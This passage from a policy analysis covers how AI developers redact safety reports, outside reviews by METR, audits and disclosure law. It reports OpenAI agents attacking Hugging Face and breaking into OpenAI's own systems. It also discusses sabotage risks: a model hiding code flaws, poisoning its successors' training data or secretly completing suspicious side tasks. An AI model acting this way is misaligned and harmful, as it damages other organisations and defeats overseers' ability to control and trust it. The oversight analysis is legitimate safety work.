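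Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but the exception may not cover information that a developer chooses to add. Suppose a biotechnology company licenses its laboratory records to a developer, which uses them to write the virology test. SB 53 requires the developer to summarise its risk assessment, but probably not to name the records or describe them at length. If the developer names or describes them anyway to make the test more convincing, the biotechnology company could sue.

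The developer can often avoid the problem by describing the material as "licensed laboratory records". California's training-data law may cause more trouble, because it requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets. The law has no exemption for trade secrets, and a private contract does not excuse a company from complying with it.

Martinez recommends that developers and suppliers rewrite their agreements to permit the specific disclosures that safety laws require or allow, perhaps with advance notice to the supplier. These changes are much easier to make before the developer has trained on the data. Without such a clause, a developer may redact too much, since losing an important data licence could cost it more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

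### What companies removed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples, because METR, a non-profit, read both the public and the private versions. The risks they assess include AI speeding up AI research until people can no longer manage the consequences.

The version of Anthropic's February 2026 report that METR read included five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even after reading them, METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and coarse questions in a survey of how people used the model, problems that publishing the five passages would not have fixed.

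The redactions in the August report mattered more. The published text described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. The unredacted text was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

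METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not have judged this from the August report, because Anthropic had removed the part that showed the uncertainty. Anthropic could have published the range "between 1.5 and 2.5" without revealing anything about how it achieved the speed-up.

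METR carried out this review as part of a wider assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For it, Anthropic shared data on its training runs and the test scores of unreleased models, and let the evaluators interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". The agreement between METR and Anthropic, not SB 53, set the terms, which let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

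*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

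Readers of the October assessment can see what independent experts concluded and where evidence is missing, which is much more than they could learn from a company's assurance alone. They still cannot check the reasoning, which matters because other experts might have read the redacted evidence differently. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's stated reason is hard to classify as commercial or safety-related. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in withholding information that would accelerate other developers, because releasing it would reduce Anthropic's lead. A company that believes AI research is already moving too fast also has a sincere safety reason not to speed up its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, and the same redactions would serve both.

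The other large developers have accepted similar terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. This let companies keep unfavourable facts out of the public report, but they had no editorial control and could not change METR's conclusions.

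OpenAI listed kinds of website but no domain names in its EU training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, and it did not mark or explain the omission. Readers can learn very little from the list about whether the model was trained on dangerous laboratory protocols. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI left out the names to protect a secret, avoid lawsuits or save itself work.

### Whether the redaction clauses favour secrecy too much

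Hattingh argues that the state bills of 2025 put trade secrets ahead of public safety whenever the two conflicted. A developer could redact anything it considered necessary to protect a secret, even if the remaining text no longer explained the risk. Nobody had to check whether the redaction was necessary, so in practice the law would treat the developer's claim as valid. SB 53 became law without fixing either problem.

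He proposes a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed that information to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages the risk. The law could still exempt some items, such as model weights, from disclosure entirely. He also proposes a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend its redactions or suggest another way to inform the public, and would publish the corrected version.

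Both ideas have precedents. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge trade secret claims and let members of the public ask it to. California already denies trade secret protection to certain "health and safety data" in another field. Hattingh also wants legislators to act early, because companies that have relied on a generous exemption for years will have a stronger claim that removing it takes their property (see "Training-data summaries and the xAI lawsuit over trade secrets").

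There are good arguments on the other side. "Reasonably informed" is a vague standard, and a developer could not know in advance which secrets it would lose. The most useful safety methods would be the most exposed, because the public most needs to understand them. A company might then invest less in them or avoid writing them down. Also, if an official wrongly orders a company to reveal a method, a later court victory cannot make rivals forget it. And a state that can examine the full text in confidence may be able to protect the public without publishing it, if it has people who understand the text (see "Letting evaluators, auditors and rival developers see confidential material").

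These objections weaken the case for the exception more than the case for the procedure. A developer with an honest reason for a redaction loses little by explaining it to an official, especially if the law postpones publication until a court has ruled. The procedure would also discourage companies from labelling embarrassing material a trade secret.

In the case of Anthropic's August report, the public arguably needed to know that the company's estimate was close to two and might exceed it, which would have helped rivals very little. The public did not need the training data behind the estimate. A narrower exception that covered results, thresholds and the uncertainty around them, but not the methods for building models, would give developers more certainty than Hattingh's wording and would still have covered the most important omission.

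### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose to the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had set out a detailed scheme of this kind in August.

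The August blueprint would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. ARI borrowed this timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC.

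Each filing would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time that AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what proportion of the AI's output human reviewers examined, and whether they had enough time and information to assess it properly.

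ARI would require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, because this information is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would publish combined figures for the industry. It could punish companies for knowingly false statements, but not merely for disclosing something truthfully, and companies that corrected their own errors in good faith would be protected. This partly addresses the concern that the companies that examine themselves most honestly will be punished for what they disclose.

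The scheme would suit a safety-focused developer fairly well, because its rivals would have to file the same figures and no company could read another's reports. The scheme's public part is probably too narrow. Anthropic has already published figures on AI-led research and the allocation of its computing, so it is hard to argue that every such number must stay confidential. If every large developer had to publish a normalised share and its trend each quarter, outsiders could see how quickly automation was advancing, and each company would reveal little more than Anthropic already has.

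Congress could also take a smaller step first, such as passing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the bill would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors, and would let federal evaluators request companies' internal measurements and the methods behind them. Evaluators could then ask for a private estimate like the one in Anthropic's August report and check how the company reached it.

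## Letting evaluators, auditors and rival developers see confidential material

When a developer removes a passage from a published safety document, an outside reviewer can still read it on the public's behalf. The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion. METR has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year.

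### How an outsider can vouch for secret evidence

Suppose the virology test from earlier sections has 500 questions, and the developer says it graded the model's answers correctly. An auditor who isn't allowed to publish the questions can pick 60 answers at random and grade them again. If the developer graded 25 of the 500 answers wrongly, the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. An auditor who finds none can publish that result and the sample size without revealing any questions.

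The same result would mean very little if the developer had chosen the 60 answers, because it could have chosen ones it knew were right. Readers therefore need to know how the auditor obtained the evidence and whether the developer could edit or block the auditor's report. The auditor also needs a virologist to read the questions and judge whether they measure a real danger, because checking the grading doesn't show that.

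### METR's review of a sabotage report

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might, acting on its own, contribute to a later catastrophe. The model might hide flaws in code, for example, or poison the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes an unusually full account of how an outside check worked:

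1. **11 February.** Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, with its proposed redactions marked. It also shared a draft critique by an internal team.
2. **Questions.** METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, through a shared Slack channel and comments on the document.
3. **25 February.** METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review, and Anthropic began revising the report.
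4. **3 and 4 March.** Anthropic sent the revised report. METR wrote a second review to match and submitted both reviews to Anthropic for clearance.
5. **12 March.** METR published both.

Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's reviews, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed since the previous model, and said this did not affect any major conclusion.

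METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report. It considered what kind of material they contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR found that it should also have cited the company's own security. METR thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

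The redacted passages did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, but some of Anthropic's private answers changed its assessment. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check of those tasks reassured METR, which downgraded its objection. Anthropic also admitted to problems with a test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments. METR's review made both admissions public, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put such information in its own report.

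METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, and some of its best criticisms required no access to confidential material. For example, Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The public system card showed that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up.

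METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use, but it means the review came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. Publishing both was a good decision, because otherwise a company that revises its report before the review comes out might appear to have needed no correction.

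### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out terms that differed from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | Anthropic's sabotage report | OpenAI's incident |
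|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The claims in Anthropic's report | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| **Access** | The full report, an internal critique and written answers | Six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers |
| **Company's control over publication** | It could redact the review or veto it | It could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms |
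| **Effect of redactions** | None on the major conclusions | None important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators said this left gaps. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

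They could not themselves search OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. Their review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases. This is a reasonable compromise, since rivals could train on long reasoning traces and a paraphrase usually gives readers the point. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

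Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Unlike METR, which depends on an invitation, the board can demand evidence.

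### What Illinois, the EU Code and the White House accord require

Illinois has gone furthest towards making outside audits mandatory rather than voluntary. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* contradicts this, reporting that New York requires a single audit.

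The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. According to the Daily Herald, these protections came partly from amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

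The auditor's report must describe the methods, the kinds of information examined, any conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply. It must also assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Illinois officials may ask to see the report, but the developer can make the same redactions for them as for the public. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the full evidence, unless the Attorney General obtains it through an investigation or lawsuit. This protects trade secrets well, but the state has few ways to notice a careless audit.

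The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) deals more with the model than with the company's paperwork. Companies that sign its safety chapter must test a systemic-risk model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

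Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, maintain adequate security, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. In its model report, the company either justifies its choice of evaluator to the AI Office or explains why it had none. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

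The voluntary White House accord is much less detailed. Its six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' minimum standards for safety controls are also not due until 31 January, so an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month to learn what to check.

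### Who pays, who chooses and whether enough auditors exist

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their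 measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

METR doesn't take payment from companies for such assessments, though at OpenAI it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on companies for access. Illinois law guarantees auditors access, but the developer decides whether to hire them again. A state could reduce both pressures by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for the cost.

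DLA Piper says the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee audit organisations, but developers would still hire them. A licence can show that an auditor is competent, and the threat of losing it may discourage lenient audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work.

Another difficulty is that Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no standards as settled as the detailed rules accountants use to check a company's finances. An auditor can easily check whether a developer published its framework and ran the tests it promised. It is harder to judge whether those tests support the developer's conclusions, as METR tried to do for Anthropic. Illinois audits may still have to address that question, because the rules they cover include a ban on misleading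 statements about catastrophic risk.

Few organisations can do this work, which is why the EU Code excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator. The European think tank interface had recommended almost the same exception, with a four-week search for an evaluator. It argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators so that developers would feel safe sharing information with them. Illinois legislators delayed the start of their law's audits from 2027 to 2028 and let auditors hire outside specialists. An accounting firm with experience of checking controls could therefore hire a few AI researchers for their knowledge. That would probably be enough for the compliance audit, but not for a review like METR's.

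### Rooms, interfaces and proofs

Some of the protection can come from technology instead of contracts. The simplest measure is a secure room, where reviewers read documents on the company's machines and take nothing away. OpenAI's investigators worked on its premises, and Illinois developers may insist on the same. But reviewers then have little time and cannot easily consult colleagues or use their own tools. The investigators at OpenAI relied on one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of the data, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. A competitor's model would have been a more independent check, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its transcripts.

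A restricted interface lets an evaluator send questions to a model without obtaining its weights. Evaluators routinely test frontier models this way. The company can remove safeguards for a particular tester or raise that tester's usage limit. It can also log every question and might then train on them, which is a problem if the questions are secret.

Secure enclaves could protect both sides. An enclave is a part of a computer chip that encrypts what it is working on, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In a virology test, the steps would be:

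1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the testing program and agree what it may output.
2. The chip produces a signed statement that it is running that exact program.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the score.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this approach involving the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in for a frontier model. It showed that the steps could work together, but not that they would be practical or secure with model weights worth billions of dollars.

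With a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that ties the developer to them without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 proofs would take about five days. Frontier models are far larger than those used in published demonstrations and may generate thousands of tokens before they answer.

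Even a proof that took little computation would establish only that the calculation was correct. It couldn't show that the questions were good, that the developer had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that a survey of 16 employees was informative. METR's main objections to Anthropic's report concerned issues like these, so better cryptography would not have settled them.

### What rival developers share with one another

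Developers want to keep their methods from rivals above all, but rivals are sometimes the ones who most need to know about a danger. A trick that gets around one model's biological safeguards may also work on others.

The main channel for warning one another is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about three subjects:

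- flaws in models and safeguards, including ways of getting around them
- threats, such as attempts to misuse or attack frontier systems
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

None of these requires a developer to explain how it trains a model. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies share, because most of the material would be dangerous to publish. Small developers and Chinese companies that don't belong to the Forum may also miss warnings that apply to their models.

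News of a dangerous capability can be commercially sensitive too. Suppose a developer tells its rivals, "Our next model can design a virus, so we are delaying its release by three months." The warning about the virus is useful, but the rivals also learn that they have three more months before they face a new product, and they may decide to delay their own releases.

### Why competition law makes developers cautious

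Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. US courts generally judge information sharing by what the companies shared and how it affected competition, rather than treating it as automatically illegal. Warning a rival about a broken safeguard therefore carries little risk, much less than exchanging prices or release dates. Companies' lawyers are careful partly because private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official guidance.

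Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between AI developers to slow down because competing on speed is unsafe could face the same objection.

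Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over that issue on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the subscribers must allege more than similar statements. They need facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors may reach the same view separately. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Companies are therefore fairly safe publicly calling for a law that slows everyone down, but would not be safe privately agreeing to delay their next models.

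Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman is probably right about ordinary warnings, which the Forum's members already share without an exemption. Amodei has a stronger case if companies want to discuss when to pause training or delay a release. Guidance would help less there. Companies would learn from it what the government intends to do, but customers could still sue, and only legislation could reliably prevent that. The danger is that rivals would use safety meetings to discuss prices or agree to release new products more slowly.

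Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of some cooperation between competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but it did not permit price-fixing and had an expiry date. Another law limits antitrust damages to actual losses, instead of three times that amount, for certain research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government. An exemption modeled on the 2015 act could let AI developers share information about flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities. Companies discussing whether to delay a model could be required to have a government official present and keep a written record, which would make it harder for them to discuss anything else.

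## What business and government customers ask to see

Unlike regulators, who check whether a developer has obeyed the law, business customers mostly ask about their own data and work. They have laws they must follow too, and they may break them by sending data to the wrong supplier. They rarely need to know how the developer built the model.

### What a hospital or a bank needs to know

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records. It will probably ask:

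- **Where do the records go?** Privacy law may restrict sending them abroad, and the developer may pay other companies to store or process them.
- **How long does the developer keep them?** An old copy can leak long after the hospital has stopped using the service.
- **Does the developer train on them?** A model can memorise a rare passage and repeat it to somebody else.
- **What changes between versions?** A new model may write more clearly but leave out an allergy that the old one always mentioned.
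- **Who pays if something goes wrong?** A patient might sue over an error, or a publisher over copied text.
- **What must the hospital show its own regulator?** In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with a company that handles patient records for it.

An EU bank has further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Its contract with a technology supplier must state where the supplier processes data. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier.

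A developer can answer nearly all these questions without telling a rival anything useful about how it trains its models. But the answers reveal a lot about the developer's security, so developers usually give them in stages.

| Stage | What the customer sees | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | System card, usage policy, privacy pages | Nothing that rivals cannot already read |
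| Security certificates | The standard, the products covered and the dates | That an outside body has checked its procedures |
| Restricted documents, under a confidentiality agreement | An auditor's full report | How it controls access to data, and which controls failed |
| Contract | Terms on data, changes and liability | What it will promise, and to whom it gives better terms |
| Audit | Records about the customer's data, perhaps on site | How its security works in practice |

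Anyone can read OpenAI's certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on information security, on its *Trust Portal*, but only customers with an account can open its latest audit report. Anthropic publishes a list of its certificates and asks customers to request the actual documents. Limiting access makes sense for security as well as commercial reasons, because an attacker could use an audit report to learn which controls failed.

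### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 test

Of the restricted documents, customers most often want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects a service and its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually six to 12 months.

Suppose a developer promises to cancel departing employees' access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that a suitable procedure exists. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and look up when each one lost access. If two of them kept access for a week, the report will list an exception, and the hospital can ask what happened.

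A SOC 2 audit can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For its 2026 report, OpenAI lists all of them except processing integrity, which is about whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even an audit of processing integrity would not normally involve grading the model's medical answers.

A report also covers only a fixed period. OpenAI's runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so customers won't learn from it that the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A later report might not mention the incident either, because the audits cover products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, and the agents escaped from a research test.

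Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, keep records and correct problems. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and no level of danger at which a company must stop.

In the virology example, a certified developer should have a procedure for deciding who assesses such a risk and who acts on a bad result. But a customer couldn't learn from the certificate what the model scored or whether the test was any good. For that, the customer needs the model report and, ideally, an outside evaluation (see "Letting evaluators, auditors and rival developers see confidential material").

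Buyers should also look at the certificate itself. StackPosture (2026), a site that tracks suppliers' security documents, lists ISO/IEC 42001 for OpenAI, but the introduction to OpenAI's own portal names only security and privacy standards. A developer's certificate also doesn't cover a customer's use of the model, though Filipsson (2025), who writes for companies adopting Claude, warns that many of these companies assume it does.

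### What the contract adds

Security promises on a company's website may not bind the company. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, advises customers to check which promises their signed agreement includes.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its API. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary of the June 2025 version, Anthropic may not train models on business customers' content, and customers own what the model produces for them. Anthropic may also suspend the service without liability for the interruption, which a hospital would want to know before relying on the model every day.

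The ban on training does not apply if the customer switches on "Development Partner Mode", which under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic train on the data the customer submits. A hospital should therefore find out who in its organisation can change that setting. Anthropic may also designate some models as "Covered Models" with extra terms, so a customer that switches to a newer model may be bound by terms that did not apply to the old one.

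OpenAI offers similar protection through separate documents. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists a data processing addendum, a business associate agreement for healthcare customers, and a choice of where to store data.

Anthropic also agrees to cover customers against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. According to ConductAtlas's summary, this protection does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other content, as most people do with a draft. Such a promise can still partly replace disclosure. A customer worried about copyright has less reason to demand a list of the training data if the developer will pay for the lawsuit, so the developer can keep the list secret. The promise does not help a customer that wants to know whether the data was suitable for medical work.

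Changes between versions cause more everyday trouble. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to test a replacement. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard, a tool for running such tests, for 30 November too, so some customers had to move their tests as well as their product. Zava advises buyers to negotiate a period in which they can use the old and new models side by side. The developer needs some extra computing power to provide this, but doesn't have to reveal any trade secrets.

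Audit rights give customers the most access. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, including inspections. A developer with thousands of business customers cannot host inspections by all of them, so it will usually offer the SOC 2 report first and try to limit any visit to records about that customer's data. The contract can exclude model weights and training code from audits, since the customer doesn't need them to check who opened its files.

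### What EU law guarantees to companies that build on a model

Most of these terms depend on bargaining power, but in the EU, downstream providers also have a legal right to some information. A hospital group that builds a symptom checker on a developer's model and offers it under its own name would normally qualify as a downstream provider, while a hospital whose staff simply use the developer's chatbot would not.

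Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, release date and licence
- the software, tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
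- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected and prepared it.

The last two items are the most sensitive, but Article 53 makes this duty subject to trade secret protection, and the Code of Practice allows fairly general answers. A developer that follows the Code's form can give downstream providers a range for the parameter count instead of the exact figure. The developer also promises to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

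Annex XII does not mention test results. A developer can hardly explain a model's limitations without citing some, but a company building a laboratory assistant has no express right to the model's virology score. It would have to find the score in the public model report or ask for it in the contract.

A downstream provider that doesn't get its documents can report the developer through a channel that the AI Office opened in 2026 for suspected breaches of the rules. The complaint must give reasons, describe the facts and name the rules that the developer has allegedly broken. The European Commission says the Office will treat the information confidentially. Small companies may still hesitate to report a supplier on which their whole product depends, because the developer can easily guess who complained if only one customer has been asking for a missing document.

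### What US federal agencies ask for

The US government started by asking for documents. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Memorandum M-26-04 from the budget office's director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies how to do this and divided the information they request into two levels.

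| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | Training steps that affect factual accuracy |
| Model, system or data cards | System prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block |
| Guides for users | Methods and results of bias tests |
| A way to report biased or untruthful answers | Training done abroad, and changes made to comply with any other government's rules |

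Large developers already publish most of the information listed in the first column. The second column is more sensitive, since a system prompt can be a trade secret and "any other government" could include California as well as the EU. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making companies disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller has only what the developer chooses to share.

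Vought also tells agencies to describe relevant requirements as "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's losses. A false statement in a system card could therefore cost a federal supplier far more than California's $1 million penalty.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. That criticism is fair, since every item in the table comes from the seller. Hickok's other criticism, that scrutiny of existing contracts is weak, is a little harsh because agencies should add the new terms before they extend a contract.

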